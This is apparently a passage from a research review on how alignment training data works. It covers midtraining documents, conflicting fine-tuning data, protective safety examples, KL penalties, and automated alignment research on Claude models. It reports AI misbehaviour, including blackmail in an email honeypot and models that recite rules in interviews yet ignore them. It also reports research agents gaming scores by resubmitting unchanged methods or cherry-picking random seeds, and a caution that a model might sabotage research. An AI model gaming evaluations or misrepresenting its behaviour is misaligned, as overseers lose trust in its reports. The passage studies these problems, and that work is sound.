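Developers can't demonstrate every behavior they want, so much of the hope for midtraining is that documents will cover the rest. To test this, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models only on examples that follow the charter, but chose cases in which two of the seven rules, the weekly limit and a tie-breaker about how often a crew has been passed over, never affect the outcome. Both rules appear throughout the documents.

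All the models, including the controls, learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, so the documents added nothing there. In cases that depended on the two other rules, charter documents raised the rate of correct choices from 19 to 53 percent on GLM and from 26 to 37 percent on Gemma 27B. The gain on GLM is substantial, but the model still chose wrongly in nearly half of these cases, so it hadn't reliably learned the rules. Fine-tuning may even have worked against these rules, because a model can get every training example right while ignoring the weekly limit.

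The gains were smaller still when the documents described the two rules without any worked examples. The researchers write that the gain fell "by a factor of" 0.73 on GLM and 0.35 on Gemma, so it is unclear whether these figures are the fraction of the gain that was lost or the fraction that remained.

A second setting used Python 4, an invented programming language in which every line ends with two semicolons, functions can't return values, and list indexes start at one. The documents covered eight rules that the researchers tested, and the fine-tuning data demonstrated four of them. The table shows how often models used the other four rules in problems designed to require them.

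| Model | Python 4 midtraining | No fine-tuning on Python 4 | 256 examples | 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 22 million tokens | 48% | 25% | 9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 56 million tokens | 60% | 59% | 24% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 40 million tokens | 41% | 28% | 11% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 200 million tokens | 75% | 68% | 50% |

Fine-tuning made models less likely to follow rules that it never contradicted. They had learned these rules from the documents and then lost them by practicing the others. The effect of the larger dose of documents lasted better. Measured against controls that almost never used these rules, GLM kept about two-thirds of the effect of 200 million tokens and about a quarter of the effect of 40 million. A test right after midtraining would have understated this benefit of the larger dose.

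Measuring only how many coding problems the models solved would have hidden the loss. They solved more after fine-tuning, including problems whose standard solutions use the undemonstrated rules, but they almost always solved those with a workaround, such as multiplying matrices with nested lists instead of the language's own operator.

### Reinforcement learning and chat answers

The documents also had less effect when reinforcement learning (RL) replaced the fine-tuning examples. For this experiment, Baines and colleagues added the changes from midtraining to a finished Gemma 4 chat model. They report that after ordinary fine-tuning on ambiguous assignments, charter documents gave the model an advantage of 34 percent over the control, but their full results show only 20 points (40 percent against 20). After RL on the same kind of assignments without reasoning, the advantage was 8 percent.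 All the models ended up choosing the cheapest crew slightly more than half the time.

A version that reasoned before answering started with a moderate advantage, which shrank slightly during RL. In its reasoning, it often used ideas from the charter to narrow down the candidates, sometimes quoting it word for word, but then picked the cheapest crew. RL on ambiguous tasks rewards both motives equally, so it may strengthen whichever one the model already favors. The experiment can't show whether this would also happen to a model midtrained and post-trained in the usual order.

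Anyone relying on interview questions would have missed the damage from conflicting examples and concluded that the midtraining had survived intact. The researchers questioned two GLM models that had read the same charter documents. One was fine-tuned only on ambiguous examples, and the other on a mix in which 2 percent of the examples favored profit. The models knew the charter's rules about equally well, and both recited them when asked how they would choose a crew and said they preferred following rules to making money. But the first model followed the charter 90 percent of the time, and the second 13 percent.

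### Conflicting data and the email honeypot

The shipping task is artificial, so it helps that Baines and colleagues also ran a version with the Model Spec Midtraining models, which are trained on documents and fine-tuning data meant to reduce misbehavior in the email honeypot. For each fine-tuning question, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write a response that violates the spec, then replaced varying shares of the good responses with these.

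Without bad responses, Qwen2.5-32B misbehaved 6 percent of the time with midtraining documents and 44 percent without them. With 2 percent bad responses, the rates were 31 and 65 percent. With 20 percent bad responses, the model with documents misbehaved 67 percent of the time, the same as a model with no alignment training. Qwen3-32B was less sensitive and returned to its original rate only with 80 percent bad responses.

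Unlike the charter documents, the midtraining documents kept nearly all of their advantage after about 200 bad examples, going from 38 points to 34. The bad examples still multiplied the misalignment rate by five. The advantage may have lasted because the bad examples were answers to ordinary questions, while the test was a long task with tools. The shipping examples, in contrast, matched their test exactly. Conflicting data probably has the most effect on the task it demonstrates.

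The original study found a flatter curve, which made midtraining look more robust to bad examples. However, that curve starts at about 50 percent misalignment with no bad data, while the study elsewhere reports 5 percent for the same condition. Results from the retested models match the lower figure, so the steeper curve is more credible.

### What is left of the case for midtraining

Most cells in the grid come from a single training run, and the models belong to only a few families. The instruction tuning was short, and AI companies may have better recipes than the public ones the researchers followed. The charter is an arbitrary set of rules about invented ships. A model has trained on a huge amount of text in favor of honesty and none in favor of the charter, so values like honesty might be harder to dislodge. But real post-training data is much messier than 8,192 clean examples, and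 a developer would struggle to guarantee that less than 2 percent of it conflicts with the intended values.

In these experiments, midtraining still determined the model's behavior where the examples were ambiguous, partly covered rules the examples didn't demonstrate, and reduced misalignment in the honeypot at every dose of bad data. It can also limit how far the effects of bad data spread. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes midtraining meant to prepare a model for later harmful examples. After fine-tuning on risky advice, one version had misalignment rates of 21 percent on similar questions and 17 percent on unfamiliar ones, compared with 49 and 41 percent without the preparation. Inoculation prompting, which needs no midtraining, did better on the similar questions and about as well on the unfamiliar ones, so the extra midtraining may not be worthwhile.

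A developer who relies on midtraining should therefore search the fine-tuning data for examples that contradict it. Finding 164 such examples is likely to help more than generating another 100 million tokens of documents.

### Choosing protective examples

A few good examples might prevent the harm that a few bad ones can do. The simplest method is to mix safety examples into the later training data, as Bianchi and colleagues did. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* tested which examples to add by fine-tuning a Llama 2 model on 20,000 general instructions plus 50 to 1,000 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset. In a first test with 50 examples of one type at a time, refusals of harmful requests protected the model best. The paper's "behavior-aware" methods therefore pick only refusals and spread them over many categories of harm.

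The table shows the average harm score of the model's answers, from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). Without safety examples it was 2.37.

| Safety examples | Random choice | Refusals, spread evenly over categories |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.59 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

The paper's headline claim is that adding 0.05 percent more data reduces harm by up to 41 percent. The 41 percent matches the result for a related selection method, which scored 1.39 with 100 examples. Since 100 examples is 0.5 percent of 20,000, the headline seems to have a misplaced decimal point. The 41 percent reduction is also measured against using no safety data, and 100 random examples already reduce harm by 22 percent.

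If we interpolate linearly between the points on the random-selection curve, it takes about 135 random examples to match 100 selected ones, 205 to match 150, and 325 to match 250, a ratio of about 1.3 or 1.4 each time. Careful selection therefore saves roughly a quarter of the examples, which is useful but much less impressive than the headline claim. At 500 examples and above, the two methods are within each other's margins of error.

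The dataset that safety examples come from can matter far more than how they are selected from it. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three chat models on seven tasks, including mathematics, translation and code, with one safety example for every hundred task examples. For Llama 3, attacks succeeded 20 percent of the time after training on the tasks alone. Adding random examples from BeaverTails, a public dataset, raised this to 59 percent, while random examples from Aegis, another public dataset, cut it to 7.5 percent. Aegis also led to fewer successful attacks than BeaverTails on the Qwen and Mistral models.

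Increasing the share of BeaverTails in the training mix made the models less safe, which Zhang and colleagues blame on noisy examples in the dataset. Even with Aegis, the attack success rate sometimes dropped at first and then rose as more data was added. The number of tokens doesn't reliably predict safety either. Choosing the examples with the longest responses gives the largest dose in tokens, but on Llama 3 it turned Aegis from protective to harmful, with attacks succeeding 54 percent of the time.

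Their own method, DataRx, looks for what the model is missing. It asks the model each harmful question in the safety dataset and compares the model's own answer with the dataset's safe one. From the model's internal activations, it estimates how strongly each answer resembles a refusal, and it calculates

score = (refusal strength of the dataset's answer) − (refusal strength of the model's own answer)

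The examples with the highest scores go into training. A question the model already refuses scores close to zero, since training on it would teach the model little. With BeaverTails, this selection brought the attack success rate on Llama 3 down to 14 percent. The earlier study's method, which spreads refusals evenly over categories, gave 28 percent, which is worse than adding no safety data. With Aegis, both methods worked well (4 and 6 percent). A simpler test supports the idea behind DataRx. When every safety example had the same stock refusal, training on questions the model had answered unsafely protected it better than training on questions it had already refused.

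### The KL penalty

All of these methods train the model to imitate written responses. A developer can use the same prompts differently, by penalizing the model if its predictions on them move away from those it made before the later training. The usual measure of this movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. At each point in a response,

KL = sum over possible next tokens y of p₀(y) · log(p₀(y) / p(y))

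Here p₀(y) is the original model's probability for token y and p(y) is the current model's. The KL is zero if the two models agree exactly. Training then minimizes

total loss = loss on the new task + β · average KL on the safety prompts

where β sets how strongly the penalty counts.

Suppose the original model starts its response to a harmful request with "Sorry" 90 percent of the time and "Sure" 10 percent. If later training makes the two equally likely, the KL divergence is 0.37. If it reverses the two probabilities, the KL divergence is 1.76. Ordinary training on a refusal only raises the probability of the one token in the written response at each position. The penalty compares the probabilities of every possible token, so the model gets much more information from each example.

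In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much a KL penalty reduces the safety data needed. They fine-tuned a small Gemma model to classify the sentiment of film reviews, using data in which 10 percent of the examples were deliberately harmful. With 10 safety examples, the model gave unsafe answers to 4.6 percent of harmful requests under the KL penalty and 31.5 percent under ordinary loss. They report that ordinary loss needed at least 100 examples to reach a similar level, so the penalty needed about a tenth as many examples from the same dataset, or fewer. Going from 10 examples to 200 under the penalty barely changed the result, so its dose-response curve was already flat at the lowest dose tested.

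Both versions also used a step that the researchers call gradient surgery. At each update, training computes the direction that would improve the new task and the direction that would improve safety. If the two conflict, SafeGrad removes the part of the task update that points against safety:

adjusted task update = g − (g · a / |a|²) · a

In this formula, g is the task's direction and a is the safety data's direction. With 20 percent harmful examples and 100 safety examples, only mixing the data gave a harmfulness rate of 32.7 percent. Gradient surgery with ordinary loss gave 11.7 percent, and adding the KL penalty lowered it to 4.4 percent.

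The protective dose also depends on the amount of harmful data. The table shows harmfulness rates with 100 safety examples.

| Harmful share of the training data | No protection | Safety examples mixed in | SafeGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.9% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 51.0% | 16.7% | 3.9% |
| 25% | 53.8% | 37.5% | 4.2% |

A developer who tested only the first row would conclude that plain mixing is good enough. The two directions hardly conflicted on harmless task data, so gradient surgery would rarely do anything there. The tenfold saving may therefore not carry over to ordinary fine-tuning.

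### Whether mixing can be enough

In 2025, another group compared seven ways to achieve what they called selective generalization, where a model learns what a dataset is meant to teach without picking up unwanted behavior elsewhere. In one experiment, they trained a Qwen3 model to give harmful medical advice and used about 300 helpful and harmless examples to try to keep it well behaved on all other subjects. Mixing these examples into the training data did not stop the misbehavior from spreading. Weighting them heavily enough to stop it made the model worse at the task it was supposed to learn. A KL penalty on the same examples gave a better tradeoff than mixing and beat more complicated methods.

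In their second experiment, they trained a small Gemma model on a harmless dataset about greatest common divisors, including cases in which the user proposes an answer and asks for confirmation. The user was always right, so the model learned to agree and began to confirm wrong answers too, even about capital cities and medicine. Protective data that showed the assistant correcting users about capitals worked mainly on nearby subjects. Only examples about common divisors stopped the model from confirming wrong answers on that subject. The results varied a good deal between runs, but they suggest that a protective dataset needs to cover the subjects where problems are likely.

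Flaws in the 300 responses may partly explain the KL penalty's advantage over mixing in the medical experiment. The responses came from another source, and some were good only compared with a worse alternative. Mixing trains the model to imitate them, including their flaws, while the penalty trains it to keep behaving as it did before. Mixing worked better when the researchers used a more varied safety dataset.

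Zhang and colleagues tested something close to this by having each model rewrite the safety responses in its own words. Rewriting the BeaverTails responses cut the attack success rate on Llama 3 from 59 to 21 percent. Rewriting the Aegis responses, which were already good, raised the rate from 7.5 to 12 percent. Using the model's own responses can remove flaws from a bad dataset, but it can also remove useful content from a good one.

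A KL penalty has the same limitation in a stronger form. It can preserve the original model's behavior but not improve on it, so it couldn't teach Claude to resist blackmail in the first place. It also doesn't always protect the model. In Vennemeyer and colleagues' experiments, a method that kept the model close to its original predictions left it no more resistant to jailbreaks than ordinary fine-tuning did.

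An efficiency ratio thus depends on both the dataset and the training objective. Suppose datasets A and B contain the same harmful requests, but A's refusals are carefully written and B's are careless. Under ordinary loss, A could easily be ten times as efficient. Under a KL penalty, the target comes from the original model instead of the written refusals, so the two might perform almost equally. A developer who plans to use the penalty would then gain little by paying for carefully written refusals.

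The choice between more data and a better objective also depends on cost. In Yi and colleagues' experiments, SafeGrad with the KL penalty used almost twice as much compute as SafeGrad with ordinary loss, and nearly four times as much as unprotected fine-tuning, partly because the original model has to run alongside the new one. Needing 10 safety examples instead of 100 saves real money if experts write them by hand. But if a model can generate the other 90 for a few cents, ordinary loss may reach the same harmfulness rate more cheaply.

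## Evidence from production models

Most of the experiments so far used small open models or fine-tuned a finished Claude model on one dataset. Production models go through a much longer training pipeline, and most of the data in it has nothing to do with alignment. Results from these models can show whether alignment data still works alongside the other data, but they are harder to interpret because developers usually change many things between one model and the next.

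Kutasov and colleagues report that between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic added documents about Claude's constitution, improved its demonstrations and made its safety training more varied. It also made many ordinary improvements to its data, RL environments and rewards. Opus 4.5 scored zero on the agentic misalignment tests, but we can't tell from that score how much each change contributed. To measure the contributions of four changes, a developer would need at least five full training runs, one with all four changes and four that each leave out a different one. Measuring every interaction between the changes would take 16 runs.

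Varying one part of the pipeline takes fewer resources. Kutasov and colleagues did this with RL environments in which users make harmful requests. In some runs, they added tool definitions and more elaborate system prompts to some of the environments and left the users' requests unchanged. The model never needed the tools, but its honeypot scores improved slightly faster in these runs, and the difference was significant. The tool definitions and system prompts changed together, so the system prompts may explain some of the difference.

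### 2,400 examples for an unfinished Claude

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether an AI model could find good alignment data for a production model. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 could create training data but couldn't change the training method.

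After each attempt, the researchers used an auditing tool called Petri to test the new model for ten kinds of bad behavior. In Petri, one model invents scenarios and talks to the model being tested, and a judge scores how badly the tested model behaves. The researchers rejected any attempt that made one of the ten behaviors significantly worse, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it more aware of being tested.

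In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets, and closed 65 percent of the safety gap. The released Opus 4.8, which had all of Anthropic's alignment training, closed 72 percent. For a single behavior, the share of the gap closed is

closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

In similar searches on open models, Chen and colleagues combined the ten behaviors with this formula:

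overall = (number of behaviors improved / 10) · (geometric mean of their closed shares)

If they also used it for Opus, 65 percent could mean that the data closed 65 percent of the gap for every behavior, or that it closed 72 percent for nine behaviors and none for the tenth. The difference would matter a great deal to a developer.

The paper is also unclear about which ten behaviors the audit covered. The main text refers to the failures in the paper's other experiments, including power seeking, reward hacking and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the data a model is processing). The appendix cited for the audit lists a different set of ten, including self-harm and child safety but none of those three. If the appendix is right, the result is only weak evidence about situations like the email honeypot.

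The checkpoint had already been through some supervised training with alignment data, so the 2,400 examples weren't its full dose. The same number might do much less for another model. When Chen and colleagues ran twelve agents for a week on each of two open chat models, the best acceptable results closed 22 percent of the gap for GLM-4-32B and 39 percent for Qwen2.5-72B. These percentages aren't strictly comparable with the 65 percent, because each model started from a different baseline.

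### Comparisons with other pipelines

Chen and colleagues say their dataset of 2,400 examples is two to three orders of magnitude smaller than those used in published open pipelines. They cite roughly 300,000 preference pairs for Tulu 3 and more than 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2-Chat, so their dataset would be about 125 times smaller than the first and 590 times smaller than the second. These ratios don't measure efficiency, because nobody has tested the datasets on the same model or shown that they produce the same behavior.

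*Tulu 3* (2024) describes an open recipe for turning Llama base models into assistants. Its 354,192 preference pairs cover many skills, including safety. Training on them raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on a math benchmark from 31.5 to 42.0 but lowered its average safety score from 93.1 to 87.2. The 70-billion-parameter model's safety score fell from 94.4 to 89.0. Both models scored higher on safety before this training, so the number of pairs can't be the dose that made them safe. The number of safety examples in the earlier supervised fine-tuning would be a better measure of that dose.

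The Llama 2 figure has a similar problem. Meta's 1,418,091 comparisons cover both helpfulness and safety, and *Llama 2* explains that Meta used them to train reward models, which then scored the chat model's responses. Even among the safety comparisons, only 18 percent paired a safe preferred response with an unsafe alternative. Meta also wasn't looking for the smallest dataset that would work, since its reward models were still improving as it collected more comparisons.

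Meta collected 27,540 examples for supervised fine-tuning, about 11 times as many as Sonnet 5 used. Its separate safety-data curve went up to about 100,000 examples, or 42 times as many as Sonnet 5 used. The ratio could therefore be 11, 42 or 590, depending on which part of the pipeline is counted, and even the 27,540 examples behind the smallest ratio include some about helpfulness.

In its announcement of the study, Anthropic makes a larger claim, that the winning dataset was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. This is a clue to the size of a current production pipeline, but the announcement doesn't define the unit of efficiency. If the unit is examples, the production procedure used about 36 million, but it could also be tokens or computing time.

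This comparison is better than the other two because both models come from the same Opus 4.8 training and were given the same audit. But they reached different scores, and near a plateau a small difference in score can mean a large difference in the amount of data needed. For example, if D million production examples hypothetically closed 72.5 · D/(D + 0.2) percent of the gap, 36 million would close 72 percent, but 1.7 million would be enough for 65 percent. The efficiency ratio at 65 percent would then be about 720 instead of 15,000.

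Production data also trains behaviors that an audit of ten behaviors doesn't measure. If a million examples teach the model to handle legal questions carefully, they add to the dose without changing the audit score.

The count of 2,400 also leaves out the feedback that Sonnet 5 received during its search. In the searches on the two larger open models, each audit took 548 conversations. If the Opus audits were the same size, judges graded more than 27,000 conversations to find the winning dataset. This feedback is also a kind of alignment data, though far less than 1.4 million comparisons, and a developer who repeated the search would need to collect it too.

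Finally, the two models were tested at different stages of training. The released Opus 4.8 had completed all its training when it scored 72 percent, while the Sonnet 5 version had just finished training on the new examples. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the gains last through extensive RL on other tasks. If further training removed half the effect, the comparison would look very different.

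### Choosing the best of many attempts

Sonnet 5's winning dataset was the best of more than 50 attempts, so its score is probably too high. If 50 datasets all had a true score of 60 percent, and each audit had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best measured score would average about 67 percent, which is 7 points too high. If the true scores instead varied with a standard deviation of 10 points, the winner's measured score would be only about 2 points too high on average.

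Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their experiments on small open models, where they compare the best of about 150 methods with human researchers' ideas. They don't raise it for the Opus result. Auditing the winner again with new scenarios would remove the bias that luck introduces.

It wouldn't remove a second bias, which comes from using the same kind of audit to guide the search and to score the result. Sonnet 5 may have found data that improves behavior more in Petri's conversations than elsewhere. The small-model experiments give some idea of how serious this bias can be, because they used Petri as an independent test. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to fix one alignment failure at a time, and the researchers ranked the resulting methods on three to five public benchmarks. For two failures, the researchers then used Petri to audit methods from different parts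 of the ranking. The table shows the Petri scores, which run from 1 to 10, with lower being safer.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Most of the improvement came between the bottom and the middle of the ranking. On deception, the top-ranked method did no better in the audit than a mid-ranked one. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may stop being informative at some point, that such small models may not be able to become much safer, or that the improvement may continue too slowly to detect with only four methods.

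Searching on a single benchmark was riskier, because gains didn't always carry over to other benchmarks. One team of agents closed 71 percent of the gap on the prompt injection benchmark it was trying to improve. On three others, its method closed 69, 2 and −12 percent. In a larger experiment on jailbreaks, the average change on benchmarks not used in the search was close to zero. Petri's scenarios are more varied than a single benchmark, so the Opus result may hold up better, but Chen and colleagues don't report a separate test of the winning Opus model.

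Agents may also learn to exploit luck. The researchers identified 39 of the 1,601 attempts in the main experiments as cheating, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a better score. One agent described this as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The researchers reported none of the 39 as winners. In an earlier study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) saw a more elaborate version: an agent tried many random seeds, kept the best model and used it to train the next one.

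Human developers also select among model versions. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's shortform* that Claude 4's reassuring test results were to be expected, because Anthropic repeated its procedure until it had a checkpoint that seemed aligned. If Anthropic chose among versions of Opus 4.8 in a similar way, the released model's 72 percent could also be somewhat too high.

The 65 percent gain is still too large to be explained by an error of a few points, since the untreated checkpoint scores zero by definition. A few thousand examples clearly improved how a highly capable model behaved in the audits, with no measured increase in over-refusal. It is uncertain how much production data those examples could replace. Chen and colleagues warn that the finding covers ten failures and doesn't directly apply to overall alignment.

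### Held-out benchmarks and larger models

The small-model experiments are better evidence that the improvements generalize. They used five open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. On the benchmarks that guided the search, the best methods closed between 26 percent (for sycophancy) and 96 percent (for reward hacking) of the gap. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also beat the untreated model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

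For each failure, Chen and colleagues then tried one method on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than the original, and the gains persisted. Some of the larger models came from another developer. For example, the method for power seeking worked on both a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 14-billion-parameter Phi model.

This is encouraging for developers who want to experiment on a small model first. However, it shows only that recipes carry over, and fixed datasets may not. About three-quarters of the agents' methods trained a model partly on its own responses, so using one of them on another model means generating new data. The test also covered only one method per failure, so it can't show whether the ranking of methods stays the same from one model to another.

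All ten reported methods also lowered scores on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points. All ten still passed the researchers' check for lost capabilities, because it could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

A method can also work on small models and then fail in production. Wen and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one. One method recovered 78 percent of the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. When they tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production infrastructure, it improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

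Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) attributes the failure partly to the agents' tendency to exploit features of the particular models and datasets they are given. It cautions that the trial covered only one idea with a simple scoring method. The task differed from reducing misbehavior, so the failure doesn't cast much doubt on the Opus result. But it shows why a 4.7-fold increase in size among small models can't replace a production test.

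### Training-set size and scores

Chen and colleagues also report that larger training sets didn't lead to better scores. They extracted the number of training examples from the agents' descriptions of 1,449 methods. For each failure, they divided the methods into ten equal groups by score and compared the average number of examples in each group.

For seven of the ten failures, the number of examples had almost no correlation with the score (between −0.12 and 0.11). Power seeking was the clearest exception, with an average of 286 examples in the lowest-scoring group and 530 in the highest. The correlation was just as strong for hallucination, but the averages were 2,730 and 2,845, a difference too small to matter much. The typical number of examples also varied between failures, from about 300 for social bias to 2,800 for hallucination.

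These results are not dose-response curves, because methods with different amounts of data also differed in how they selected examples and trained the model. If an agent added data whenever a method did badly, weak methods would tend to have the largest datasets, even if the extra data had improved every one of them. Chen and colleagues make the same point, and say the result doesn't show that adding data to a fixed method would be useless.

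Another of their experiments suggests that the training objective mattered more than the data. They repeated the search for sycophancy with different restrictions:

| What the agents could change | Share of the gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| Choice of public data, with ordinary SFT | 6.0% |
| Any data, with ordinary SFT | 4.5% |
| Any data, with SFT and a KL term | 18.7% |
| Anything | 26.4% |

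Each row comes from one search on one 2-billion-parameter model, so the small difference between the first two rows means little. But if the pattern holds for larger models, restricting Sonnet 5 to ordinary data work may have made its search harder, and a better objective might have needed fewer examples.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5

According to Kutasov and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only production models that Anthropic trained on synthetic honeypots (staged temptations). Anthropic trained models from Opus 4.5 onward on broader data, which allows a natural comparison of the two approaches. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 both score near zero on blackmail, but in situations far from its training data, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves much more often than Opus 4.5 or either Claude 4.6 model.

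This fits the other evidence that honeypot data mainly fixes behavior in honeypots. It also extends the experiment behind the 28-fold figure by showing the difference in finished models, after all their other training.

The cause is less certain, because the two models differ in much more than their alignment data. Opus models are larger than Sonnet models, and a more capable model might generalize better from any data. Sonnet 4.6 is some evidence against that explanation, since it misbehaves less than Sonnet 4.5 and belongs to the same line, but it is also a later model with other improvements.

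Comparing Sonnet 4.5 with Opus 4.5 couldn't produce an efficiency ratio for their data, even if Anthropic published the size of both datasets. Suppose Sonnet 4.5 had 100 million tokens of honeypot data and Opus 4.5 had 10 million tokens of broader data. The broader data wouldn't necessarily be 10 times as efficient on the blackmail test, because each model might have reached a blackmail rate of zero with a small fraction of its data. In unfamiliar situations the two models behave differently, so there is no shared level of behavior at which to compare doses. Any ratio would also mix the effect of the data with that of the base model.

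An outside test by UK AISI has the same limitation. The institute placed Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Opus 4.5 in simulated research work and found no sabotage by any of them, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding. The institute also notes that a sophisticated model might sabotage research only when it is confident of success.
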